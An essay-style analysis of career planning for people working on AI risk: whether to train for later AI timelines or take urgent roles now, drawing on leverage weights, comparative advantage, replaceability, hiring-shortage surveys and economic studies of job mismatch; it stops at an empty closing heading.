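Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. In *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Todd recalled that respondents to old surveys from the Coordination Forum, an effective altruism gathering, typically expected ten times the resources to produce three times the impact. If both figures held for alignment work, the value of adding one more person would fall by 5–11% a year as the field grew.

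The middle of Levin's first period is about five years before the middle of the next eight. Over five years, a fall of 5–11% a year gives a *w* of between 1.3 and 1.8. The degree would then have to add between 43% and 60% to the student's impact, so Levin's 40% would fall short by 3 to 20 percentage points. These inputs are weak too, because the growth figure describes a whole movement rather than alignment research, and the survey figure is a recollection of people's guesses. But they suggest that crowding alone could justify some extra weight on early scenarios, though not a weight of 3.

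On longer timelines, the field has more years to train researchers and start organisations, so as a whole it could reduce more risk, even though each extra person adds less. Forethought counts this in favour of longer timelines. Someone deciding about their own career should mostly care about what one more person adds, unless they expect to train researchers or start an organisation themselves.

### Predictability, risk and the order of the deadlines

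Greenblatt also thinks it is easier to aim work at short timelines. If AI arrives within a couple of years, people already know which countries and companies will probably build it, roughly which techniques they'll use, and who will be in government. He adds that people think more practically about a problem when it is close.

If AI arrives in 2035, almost all of this is uncertain. Toby Ord notes that by then the current leading companies might have failed in a crash, China might have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment might have changed what the public wants done about AI. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. Many people in AI safety also think that most early alignment research is unlikely to be useful, largely because researchers couldn't foresee what advanced systems would be like.

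The difficulty of predicting what the world will look like in 2035 is a good reason not to spend 2027 writing detailed regulations for it, but a weaker reason not to study. As Levin notes, a master's degree is fairly flexible, so a person can use it in whatever situation turns up. Research aimed at longer timelines loses value both from crowding and from having to guess about the future, while the degree loses value mainly from crowding. Applying the full leverage weight to career capital therefore probably discounts it too much.

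Greenblatt also argues for concentrating on short timelines because he thinks they are more dangerous, and that most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. He says this argument is sensitive to his views on risk, and it is in fact very sensitive to them. People often assume that the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. On such a curve, a little extra effort raises the chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without it, so extra effort helps most when that chance is 50%.

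Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster if AI comes soon and a 90% chance if it comes later. The same work then achieves 2.8 times as much on short timelines. A pessimist might put those chances at 5% and 50%. The work then achieves 5.3 times as much on long timelines, because avoiding disaster on short ones is close to hopeless. People who are very worried about AI may therefore have more reason to plan for a late arrival.

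Another argument for focusing on early arrival is that nobody can go back and prepare for it once the date has passed. In 2023, an organiser concerned with student outreach gave an example in which only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If it hasn't arrived after 10 years, all 500 will spend the next decade preparing for the later date. So even a planner who wants both dates to get equal effort should have everyone prepare for the earlier one first.

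Equal effort doesn't necessarily produce the best result, and some work for the later date can't wait because it takes a fixed number of consecutive years, however many people join in. Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. Career capital often takes years to build too. If the graduate spends two years on something quick before starting her six years of preparation, she'll be ready in eight years instead of six.

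Greenblatt replies that work for short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives soon. Research on interpreting AI models and most domestic rules for AI companies help in either case. Someone working their way up from local office to national politics has much less to offer if AI arrives when they are halfway there. This gives people who can't decide between two plans a reason to choose the quicker one, but not if the quicker one is a poor fit and teaches them nothing they would use later.

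### Careers made up of brief windows

One of the policy advisers who consider a six-year doctorate close to indefensible contrasts two kinds of career. In an ordinary career, a person might earn 2 "impact points" a year for more than 30 years, so it makes sense to accept some low-impact years early on to gain credentials. The adviser now tells people to plan for a career in which most of the points come from a few short periods whose timing nobody can reliably predict.

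The adviser draws a comparison with March 2020, when covid suddenly made years of pandemic planning, or the lack of it, matter. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing the plans that governments now needed, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted fast. They weren't necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. For AI policy, the adviser recommends doing steady work now while maintaining contacts and staying free to drop everything when an opportunity arises.

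The case against a long degree rests on the claim that most windows for impact will open soon, not on the windows being brief. If a window is as likely to open in one year as in another, someone who will be twice as effective after the degree gains just as much from it, on average, as they would in a career where impact comes evenly, though their results will vary more. March 2020 doesn't settle the question, since some of the people who mattered then had prepared for years.

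Greenblatt's shares help check that claim for a six-year PhD from January 2027 to December 2032. He places 60% of decision importance after 2032. If the student does nothing useful before finishing, the PhD has to multiply their later impact by about 1.7 to break even. With Levin's leverage weights, only 32% of the importance remains, and the PhD has to multiply later impact by 3.1. If only 10% remained, the PhD would have to multiply later impact by 10.

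At 1.7, a PhD is easy to defend for someone who suits it. At 3.1, it is risky but could still be worthwhile in a field that requires the degree. It is as unreasonable as the adviser thinks only at something like the last figure. That figure requires believing that nearly everything important will be over by the early 2030s, which Greenblatt doesn't believe despite having short timelines.

Doctoral students can also act when an opportunity arises. In a reply to Todd, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI said that people who come to the group for career advice often tell her a PhD is obviously ruled out, as though they could have no effect until they finished one. She thinks being a PhD student can give a person authority, some income and the time to organise other students, as she did for effective altruism at Harvard. Organising would be harder for someone whose laboratory expects them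 there six days a week.

### How good the future is that people are protecting

Greenblatt has some sympathy with the objection that perhaps much of the work should go towards improving the future, not only preventing disaster, and that improving the future may have more leverage on longer timelines. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought developed this into a calculation. Preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future people get instead, and they think that future depends on when AI arrives.

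They compare three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, one of the current leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, and progress then speeds up very fast. By 2035, governments and businesses have had time to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario. By 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to be in the lead.

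MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance that humanity gets past several dangers, assuming it has already avoided an AI takeover. Each row of Taylor's estimates also assumes success in the rows above it.

| Taylor's estimated chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
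| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four together | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(Forethought gives the last figure as 0.14, but the four estimates multiply to 0.16.) On Taylor's figures, the future is worth about 29% more if AI R&D is automated in 2035 than in 2027. MacAskill is far more pessimistic about people's values. His totals are 4.4% for 2027 and 6.8% for 2035, but their ratio is similar, at 1.54. They therefore summarise the future as worth 30–50% more in the medium scenario than in the short one.

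A person can compare this directly with how much risk they expect to reduce. If they could lower the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is, so they would then multiply the good done in each by its probability.

The 30–50% figure is fragile because most of it comes from the rows on values and moral reflection. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his figures for moral reflection. In those rows, they worry about leaders who lock in hasty values, and about small groups that hold a lot of power but don't meet the strict definition of extreme concentration (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything). MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day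 they might have estimated that the future goes best on short timelines.

The correction also isn't very large beside the weights Levin used. If his 3 measures only how much more risk a person can reduce before 2029, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves a weight of roughly 2 to 2.3, and the master's degree would still lose. The correction could matter more for someone starting from the lower weights that crowding alone suggests. Dividing 1.3 or 1.8 by the same numbers gives between about 0.9 and 1.4, and the degree ties at a weight of 1.2.

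MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and can do useful work immediately, could plausibly reduce enough extra risk on short timelines to make up for the less valuable future. The field would be short of such people because nobody could train new ones fast enough. MacAskill and Taylor therefore don't conclude that everyone should plan for 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor reach a different conclusion for funders, and point them towards scenarios nearer 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in a year or two, because organisations can't grow that quickly. With more time, funders could build up projects gradually. If progress is slower, they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that humans can still control, which would absorb far more money than hiring people does.

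MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest an even later target, 2045, for people who work on improving the future, for example by making AI-assisted coups harder. Such work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely on longer timelines, though they don't know whether the work would achieve more or less by then. This gives readers who worry mainly about concentration of power a reason to invest in skills, though it may not give one to people working on takeover risk.

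The graduate isn't in any of these groups yet and can't do high-value work right away, so the argument for experienced researchers doesn't apply to her, even though she cares about the same risk. On a short timeline, she can do only what a new engineer can do after a year of training.

### Why a student and a senior official should aim at different years

Benjamin Todd's advice centres on this difference between people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), he says the timeline that matters for a career runs from now to the years when a person can have the most impact. For people focused on AI, those are probably the years just before and after AGI, though if progress is slow there could be important things to do 10 or 15 years later. He thinks everyone should plan at least 5 or 10 years ahead.

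The crossing curves that Todd described to 80,000 Hours can be used to find a person's best year. Waiting another year helps as long as growth in the person's ability outpaces the combined decline in their leverage and their chance of still being in time.

An invented example shows how much this varies between people with the same forecast. Suppose a student and a senior official both put the median length of the window at five years and expect leverage to fall by 8% a year. Together these cut the expected value of a given piece of work by about 20% a year. The student's ability grows by 60% a year for three years, 30% a year for the next three, and 10% a year after that. The official starts out 30 times as able as the student but improves by only 5% a year.

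| Years from now | Student's ability | Student's expected yearly impact | Official's ability | Official's expected yearly impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 34.7 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 40.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 48.9 | 5.2 |

The student should aim to be well placed in about six years, even though that will probably be too late. The official should do whatever is most useful now. At a decline of 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if ability grows by 25% a year. Growth that fast is common early in a career but rare near the top. This is why Todd advises younger people to prepare for medium-term scenarios and says established people can concentrate on short ones.

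The same calculation limits how much training an established person should do. Todd says that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive gets the year back in roughly four or five years. That holds if later years count as much as the present one. If the value of a year's work falls by 10% a year, it takes about eight years, and if it falls by 20% a year, the person never gets it back. A mid-career analyst considering a year-long course would need to expect a gain of more than 20%, or be able to keep working while she takes it.

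Career stage only approximates how fast someone's ability is growing. A senior lawyer who has just moved into AI policy may improve as quickly as a student, and a student who has already published useful alignment research may gain little from another degree. The target year also depends on the forecast and the leverage estimate. If the value of a year's work fell by 30% a year instead of 20%, the student's best year would come after three years, which leaves time for a master's degree but not a PhD.

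## Comparative advantage when many people are choosing

People with the same forecast can have reason to aim at different years even if they are at the same career stage. A few thousand people work on AI safety, and how much one more adds to a given kind of work depends on how many are already doing it.

In a 2023 reply to Lawsen, Todd considered how a whole community might divide its effort if transformative AI were equally likely to arrive within 10 years, somewhat later or much later. He thought the best split might be something like 70% of people on the early scenario and 15% on each of the others, because work on the early one has more leverage.

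Splitting the effort makes sense only if each extra person adds less than the one before. Otherwise everyone should work on whichever scenario scores highest. If each doubling of the workforce on a scenario adds the same amount of value, the best share for each scenario is proportional to its probability times its leverage. Todd's 70% share for the early scenario then implies that work on it has about 4.7 times the leverage of work on either of the others. Levin's weight of 3 would give a share of 60%. That leaves 30% to 40% of people who should prepare for later dates, including some who have short timelines themselves.

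That minority should be the people who lose least by ignoring the early scenario. One forum summary of the arguments suggests that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. A safety researcher at an AI company may be able to change how it tests next month's model, but a 16-year-old can't, so the 16-year-old loses very little by preparing for 2035, even if they are sure that AI will arrive in 2028.

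Jobs within one field can also suit different timelines. According to the same summary, work on an AI developer's internal policies can matter on very short timelines, US government policy work can matter on nearly all timelines, and work on Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and longer ones. The graduate could therefore prepare for a different timeline without leaving policy.

### Two people who both pick the urgent role

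Suppose the graduate and an experienced software engineer both estimate a median window of 2.5 years. With that window and the graduate's fit ratio of 0.3, a year of retraining followed by engineering is worth 1.2 times as much to her as the six-year policy path. The figures below are invented units of expected impact and already allow for the chance of being too late.

| | Engineering on a safety team | Policy writing |
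|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 3 |
| Graduate | 6 | 5 |

Deciding alone, each of them picks engineering. They are right if the team can make full use of both, because he adds 10 and the graduate adds 6, for a total of 16. If she went into policy instead, she would add 5, for a total of 15. But suppose one senior researcher has to supervise them both, and the graduate adds only half of what she would have added as the only recruit. The two engineers then produce 13, which is 2 less than if she had gone into policy. She should join the team as its second recruit only if she would add more than 5 there, or five-sixths of what she would have added as the only recruit.

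Supervision does seem to limit safety teams in this way. MATS, the training programme that Kidd helps run, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more.

Crowding doesn't reverse every decision. If crowding halves the graduate's value on the team, her break-even median falls from 2.9 years to 1.8, so with a median of one year she should still become an engineer.

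She could also get her comparative advantage wrong by measuring herself against different people for each job, which *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes as a common error. If she compares her coding with professional engineers' and her writing with her classmates', she learns very little about which job to leave to someone else.

### If someone else would take the job

How good a person would be at a job is only a starting point for estimating what they would add to an organisation, because somebody else may do the job if they turn it down. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) describes an approach, usually called replaceability, that counts only the difference between what the person would achieve in the job and what somebody else would achieve in their place.

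The graduate would produce 6 units a year as an engineer and 20 as a policy writer. The table shows how her fit ratio changes depending on who would otherwise take each post. The last column gives the break-even median for a five-year wait.

| Engineering post without her | Policy post without her | What she adds in engineering | What she adds in policy | Fit ratio | Break-even median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
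| Empty | Empty | 6 | 20 | 0.3 | 2.9 years |
| Someone producing 5 | Someone producing 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 years |
| Someone producing 5 | Empty | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.2 years |
| Empty | Someone producing 10 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 6.8 years |

So a poor fit can reduce her impact much more than the plain ratio of 0.3 suggests if many similar engineers want the post, and much less if nobody else would fill it.

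80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out that the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends on how ability varies among the applicants. Suppose 100 people apply and the employer correctly picks the best. If their ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best applicant averages about 138 and the runner-up about 132, a gap of 4%. Suppose instead that a few people are far better than the rest, and each time the level of ability doubles, one-eighth as many people exceed it. Then the runner-up averages only two-thirds of the best applicant's ability, however many people apply.

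In surveys, employers in the effective altruism movement have put the gap between their first and second choices at about a third of the value of the post. A forum commenter pointed out that, taken literally, this means they would be as happy with their first choice working 68% of full time as with their second choice working full time. The commenter would put the gap considerably lower, especially for junior posts. Even if employers are right about their best candidates, the graduate wouldn't be among the best in engineering. A middling engineer who narrowly gets a job has probably beaten someone of similar ability.

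Replaceability can also make a job look less useful than it is, because the rejected candidate can do useful work elsewhere. If the engineer she beats would have produced 5 units in that post and instead produces 4 in another that would have stayed empty, her taking the job adds 5 units in total (6 − 5 + 4). In a field where people share aims and many posts are open, her original fit ratio may be closer to the truth. *The value of coordination* therefore recommends that people in such a community look for their comparative advantage within it.

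Some jobs stay unfilled when the chosen candidate says no. When Coefficient Giving offered Jake Mendel a job choosing which technical safety research to fund, it told him that it had no other candidates left to make an offer to if he declined. Mendel writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that if someone turns down an offer from the team, the most likely result is one fewer hire. The team had roughly tripled both its headcount and its grants within a year, and thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. This suggests the newer staff weren't just doing what their colleagues would have done anyway.

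Mendel was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress how much each applicant mattered. But if the team needed people so badly, why didn't it lower its standards? Mendel expected it to lower them slightly, but thought that lowering them much further would cause diffuse, long-term harm. He conceded that the team might have the balance wrong.

### The dispute over setting shares

Tristan Cook, who suggested raising the personal fit bar for PhDs, thought the community should ideally estimate how many of its members should do one, taking their fit into account. Cook didn't think anyone had done this.

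Cook also objected to advising people that timelines shouldn't much affect their decision about a PhD. Cook thought this was false as a claim about all possible timelines. If the adviser meant only that timelines don't matter much given when AI will probably arrive, Cook argued, the adviser should explain how the advice would change with the forecast. Cook's "highly speculative" guess was that Lawsen's post would lead a few more people to do PhDs when fewer people should be doing them.

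Lawsen doubted that setting shares was a sensible approach at all, but admitted to not having argued the point.

One argument for Lawsen's view is that a planner wouldn't have enough information. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, relies on a 2023 estimate as the latest good count of people in the field. A planner who doesn't know how many people work on AI safety can't tell whether too many of them are doing PhDs, and has no power to move them anyway. It would also be hard for a planner to judge how well a particular PhD suits a particular person, and Lawsen thought this fit mattered most.

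But people choosing for themselves have produced a field tilted towards research. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and support people entering AI safety, counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows during the year. They found about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows. By their estimate, a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do the other work, such as running programmes and organisations.

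Kairos and Constellation think fewer people are aiming for the other roles partly because of anxiety about short timelines, and also because research programmes have grown and some older entry routes have disappeared. If they're right, many people reacted to the same forecast by heading for the same kind of job, much as the graduate and the engineer did.

Cook's question therefore seems worth asking even though nobody can answer it precisely. A person can notice that another role has far fewer qualified applicants without knowing the ideal number of researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that members of a community treat their careers as a portfolio by specialising more and spreading out. Employers can help too. Mendel invited people who would want the job only if it would otherwise stay empty to say so when applying, and promised to tell them if enough good candidates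 applied.

### Which roles are hardest to fill

In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said the organisation had surveyed employers it considers impactful about their biggest shortages, and that many had named operations. Operations work includes managing people, accounting, hiring and finding offices. He called communications "another huge bottleneck" and said there was still a huge need for people in policy and government.

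The published evidence is stronger for operations than for communications. In 2025, 38 leaders of organisations working to make AI go well responded to a survey by Todd and a colleague. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists the people these leaders found hardest to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Communications isn't on the list. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a response rate or say how many leaders named each group.

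80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* combines this survey with another by an unnamed grantmaker. In both, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. 80,000 Hours gives no sample size or method for the grantmaker's survey.

Kairos and Constellation provide better support for what Todd said about communications. They spoke to about 30 senior leaders over six months and report that the hardest people to find are generalists, founders, communications professionals, chiefs of staff, and senior operations people who also know a subject such as cybersecurity. Research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may draw hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 from people who are competent, committed to the mission and knowledgeable enough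 about AI safety. Kairos and Constellation published these findings while recruiting for a new programme to train generalists, so they had an interest in showing a shortage.

Senior researchers are scarce too. The organisations MATS interviewed wanted people who could work with little supervision, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar need, based on conversations with hiring managers. Lawsen suggested in 2023 that experienced research leads might become more useful as the field grew, because most newcomers were juniors who needed direction.

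MATS also found strong demand for "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work. MATS calls the results a synthesis of impressions and says it did relatively few interviews about governance.

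Information about policy employers is especially scarce, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost nothing current and public about their needs. It also says that much of what is published about the field as a whole comes from a few sources, particularly MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving. The surveys may therefore agree partly because they draw on the same small group of people.

Job advertisements provide a check that doesn't rely on leaders' memories. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Information security stands out at AI companies, where nearly half the posts required it. But advertisements show what employers want, whether or not it is hard to find, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

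### What employers mean by a shortage

A job can be hard to fill because few people could do it well, or because the employer's standards are too high or its selection process is poor. In interviews about mid-career moves into AI safety, one hiring manager described routinely finding at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go further. This is hard to reconcile with the 0 to 5 that Kairos and Constellation report, unless employers mean very different things by "qualified".

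In a February 2026 forum discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one participant argued that if these problems were urgent on a 5–10 year timeline, employers would be expanding quickly and training strong people who weren't perfect matches, much as technology companies hired during the pandemic. Limited capacity for supervision explains some of employers' caution in research, but less of it in operations, where 80,000 Hours says busy staff hesitate to spend time training newcomers.

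*AI safety is maturing* examines how the field hires generalists. A critic of the study thought researchers should interview people in established industries about how they solved their hiring problems. The critic also suspected that the field couldn't define what its own organisations needed, in which case a survey of their leaders would repeat their mistakes about those needs.

Employers also know more about filling their next vacancy than about which work reduces the most risk. They can't report vacancies at organisations that don't exist yet. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence either way on whether the field has too few founders.

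These lists can go out of date quickly, especially if readers act on them. If a few hundred people responded to the April findings by training as programme managers, they could fill much of the gap and then have trouble finding work. Someone who needs three years to prepare for a scarce role has reason to find out how many others have started preparing for it. When a reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked, but thought its categories of researcher still made sense.

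### Whether an urgent role already suits the person

Experienced people may often not have to choose between fit and urgency. Someone who has run operations while a startup grew from 30 people to 100 has the kind of background that 80,000 Hours says organisations struggle to find. They could help soon without switching to engineering work that fits them poorly. They would still need to learn about AI safety, but several of the leaders surveyed in 2025 thought a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

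The graduate is also better placed than she supposed. Her writing could make her a good fit for communications, and the same leaders thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty to make an impact in an AI policy role. If she can do useful policy work after three years instead of six, she waits only two years longer than she would for engineering. At her fit ratio of 0.3, this lowers her break-even median from 2.9 years to 1.2.

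Her main difficulty is getting the first job. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eight organisations are a small sample, but the count is consistent with *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It describes employers in operations who want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people who are one or the other.

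Some employers respond by promoting juniors. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy, such as how to budget if AI may arrive soon. Kairos and Constellation think motivated juniors can learn generalist work fast enough to be useful even if timelines are under three years.

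A person may not know that a role suits them until they try it. One technical researcher almost turned down a job as co-director of an AI safety group in Cambridge in 2024, and took it planning to return to research after a year. They found they preferred running projects and managing people, and were soon managing hiring and programmes at a larger organisation. They think the move did at least ten times as much good as what they would have done otherwise. People who tried the same thing and disliked it are less likely to have written about it.

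## Studies of how much fit changes what people achieve

The graduate's fit ratio of 0.3 is made up, and the researcher who thought moving into management did ten times as much good was judging only their own career. Nobody seems to have measured fit ratios in alignment work. But psychologists and economists have spent decades studying how much output varies between people in other jobs, and how much people lose by doing work that doesn't suit them.

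### How unequal output is

In *How much does performance differ between people*, Daniel and Todd reviewed research on jobs ranging from delivering mail to founding companies. In some of these jobs, output is heavy-tailed, which means a few people produce a large share of the total. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total value. By comparison, height isn't heavy-tailed, and the tallest 1% of men account for only about 1.1% of all men's combined height.

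| Measure of output | Share from the top 1% | Person at the 90th percentile, compared with the median | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.5% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Work in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 1.8% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Papers written by career scientists | 4.0% | 2.1 times | 3.8 times |
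| Citations to career scientists | 7.2% | 3.1 times | 7.5 times |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 46% | 3.8 times | 26 times |

(Daniel and Todd give shares of 3.0% for mail carriers and 3.7% for cooks, but the spread they report for those jobs implies about half as much, so the table uses the lower figures.)

Relative to the average, output varies about one and a half times as much in jobs such as doctor or lawyer as it does among cooks. Policy writing and engineering are probably at least as complex as those jobs.

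Psychologists disagree about how far the pattern extends. A 2012 article proposed that individual job performance follows a power law, an especially heavy-tailed distribution. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence for it. Daniel and Todd also think researchers can rarely tell a power law from similar distributions. The difference matters mostly for the very best performers, so the graduate can ignore it unless she expects to be one of them.

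Luck is a more important problem for her, because large differences in what people achieve don't help her choose work if they come from chance. Daniel and Todd describe a study of 2,887 physicists with long publishing careers. Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations to each paper as the author's ability multiplied by luck. Luck explained most of the difference in citations between single papers, but it largely averaged out over a whole career. Physicists at the 90th percentile of ability got about 1.8 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist.

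Some of these differences are already measurable in teenagers, since each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later in mathematics, and ten points with about 55% more. Daniel and Todd conclude that predictable performance is heavy-tailed in science and probably in other complex work, though they were slightly less confident after the review that very heavy tails are common.

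Drawing on the review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) suggests that in fields like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. That overstates the difference in citations. In the review, a scientist at the 90th percentile gets about 1.5 times as many citations as one at the 80th, and a scientist at the 95th gets about twice as many. Luck accounts for part of these differences.

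### From differences between people to a gap between two jobs

The fit ratio compares one person's performance in two jobs, so a wide spread in performance between people isn't enough to determine it. The ratio also depends on how closely performance in one job tracks performance in the other. If the best policy writers would also make the best engineers, a few people could produce most of the output in both fields, and hardly anyone would have much reason to prefer one field to the other.

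Test scores give a rough idea of how closely different abilities go together. In an American sample, mathematical and verbal ability had a correlation of 0.78, while social ability had a correlation of about 0.3 with each of them. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The table below assumes that a person's performance in two roles has a correlation of 0.5 and that a typical person does equal good in each. It is calculated from Daniel and Todd's figures and doesn't come from their review.

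| If output in both roles varies as much as | The median person's *q* | One person in ten has a *q* below |
|---|---|---|
| Work in medium-complexity jobs | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Work in complex jobs, such as doctor | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Citations to scientists | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The assumed correlation makes a moderate difference. In complex jobs, the median person's *q* would be 0.82 with a correlation of 0.8, and 0.65 with no correlation.

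Without engineering's higher average value, the graduate's *q* would be 0.25, a fourfold gap. About one person in 500 has a gap that large between two roles if output varies as it does among doctors and lawyers, and about one in nine if it varies as much as citations do. These figures assume the two roles are picked at random, so they will tend to understate the gap for someone who has already done unusually well at one thing and is thinking of leaving it for another.

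### What a poor match costs workers

Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2018), in *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, followed 1,992 Americans from a survey that began in 1979. The participants took aptitude tests when they were young, and a US government database describes the skills each occupation requires. The researchers ranked workers by their mathematical, verbal and social ability, and occupations by how much of each ability they require. They measured mismatch by adding up the gaps between a worker's ranks and their occupation's, giving social skills the least weight. Workers whose abilities are well above what their job needs also count as mismatched.

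After ten years in an occupation, workers at the 90th percentile of mismatch earned 6.8% less than workers at the 10th percentile, allowing for ability, education and experience. Workers at the 90th percentile of mismatch in their earlier occupations earned 9.4% less than those at the 10th. A worker who has been badly matched both now and in the past therefore earns about 15% less than one who has always been well matched. The effects were larger for college graduates. For them, the effect of past mismatch nearly doubled, so their total loss would be a little over 20%.

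On these figures, *q* is about 0.85 for the average worker and just under 0.8 for a college graduate. Very little of the loss appears at the start. The gap from current mismatch is 4.1% after five years and keeps widening, because badly matched workers learn more slowly. If this applies to alignment work, someone who expects only three useful years loses less by taking a poorly suited job than someone who expects thirty.

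The early loss may not be so small. Fredriksson, Hensvik and Skans (2015), in *Mismatch of Talent*, studied about 155,000 men who started new jobs in Sweden between 1997 and 2008. Nearly all Swedish men of that generation had taken military enlistment tests at about 18, which scored them on four cognitive abilities and on four traits such as emotional stability. The researchers compared each new employee's scores with those of men who had done the same job at the same workplace for at least three years, reasoning that people who stay in a job tend to have the right abilities for it. They then compared new employees who started the same job in the same year with each other.

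Among men with less than five years' work experience, starting pay was unrelated to mismatch. But for each standard deviation of extra mismatch, these men were 2.2 percentage points more likely to leave within a year, and if they stayed, their pay grew about 5% less over three years. For more experienced men, mismatch lowered starting pay by 1.4% and had much less effect on whether they left. Fredriksson and colleagues suggest that neither the worker nor the employer can see a poor match when the worker has no track record. An inexperienced worker's starting pay is therefore a poor guide to how well the job suits them.

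They estimate that mismatch costs the average inexperienced worker 13% of earnings in the year after starting, compared with a perfect match. Their direct estimate was much smaller, but they scaled it up to allow for errors in measuring mismatch. The loss comes mostly from people losing their jobs and disappears within five years.

In the American study, by contrast, past mismatch lowers pay for the rest of a career. The two results may be compatible. The Swedish study followed men who started in a badly matched job, and many of them then moved to other work. The American measure averages over every earlier occupation, so a high score usually means years of poor matches. A graduate who tries engineering for a year and leaves probably does herself little lasting harm.

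The Swedish data also suggest that a job title is an unreliable guide to fit. Mismatch with the particular job predicted lower pay and early departures better than mismatch with another job chosen at random from the same occupation. The graduate might fit one policy team well and another badly. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point with a study of star investment analysts, who tended to fall in the industry rankings after a rival firm hired them.

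### Why lost wages may understate lost impact

Employers usually pay well-matched workers for only part of their extra output. *Outside options and the sharing of match-specific rents* (Ek, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of Swedish enlistment data to study men who moved from one job to another. Its estimates suggest that workers get about 40% of the value a good match adds beyond what they could have got elsewhere.

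If that share applied to the American workers, a 15% loss of pay would mean a loss of nearly 40% of output, and *q* would be about 0.6. This calculation is crude because it applies one country's bargaining estimate to another. Guvenen and colleagues' own model also assumes that workers are paid exactly what they produce, and under that assumption there would be nothing to correct. But the calculation shows how low *q* could be without contradicting the wage data.

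Employers also screen out the worst matches before they can appear in the data. Few people who can't program, for example, ever work as software engineers. Pursuing a role that someone could barely do is therefore likely to reduce what they achieve by more than any of these studies found, although much of that loss would come from never getting the job.

Pay is a particularly poor guide to impact in research and policy. A charity with fixed salary bands may pay someone who writes an influential brief the same as a colleague whose briefs nobody reads. If impact varies as much as citations do, a person's impact could differ much more than their pay between their best and second-best roles.

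### How well people can tell in advance

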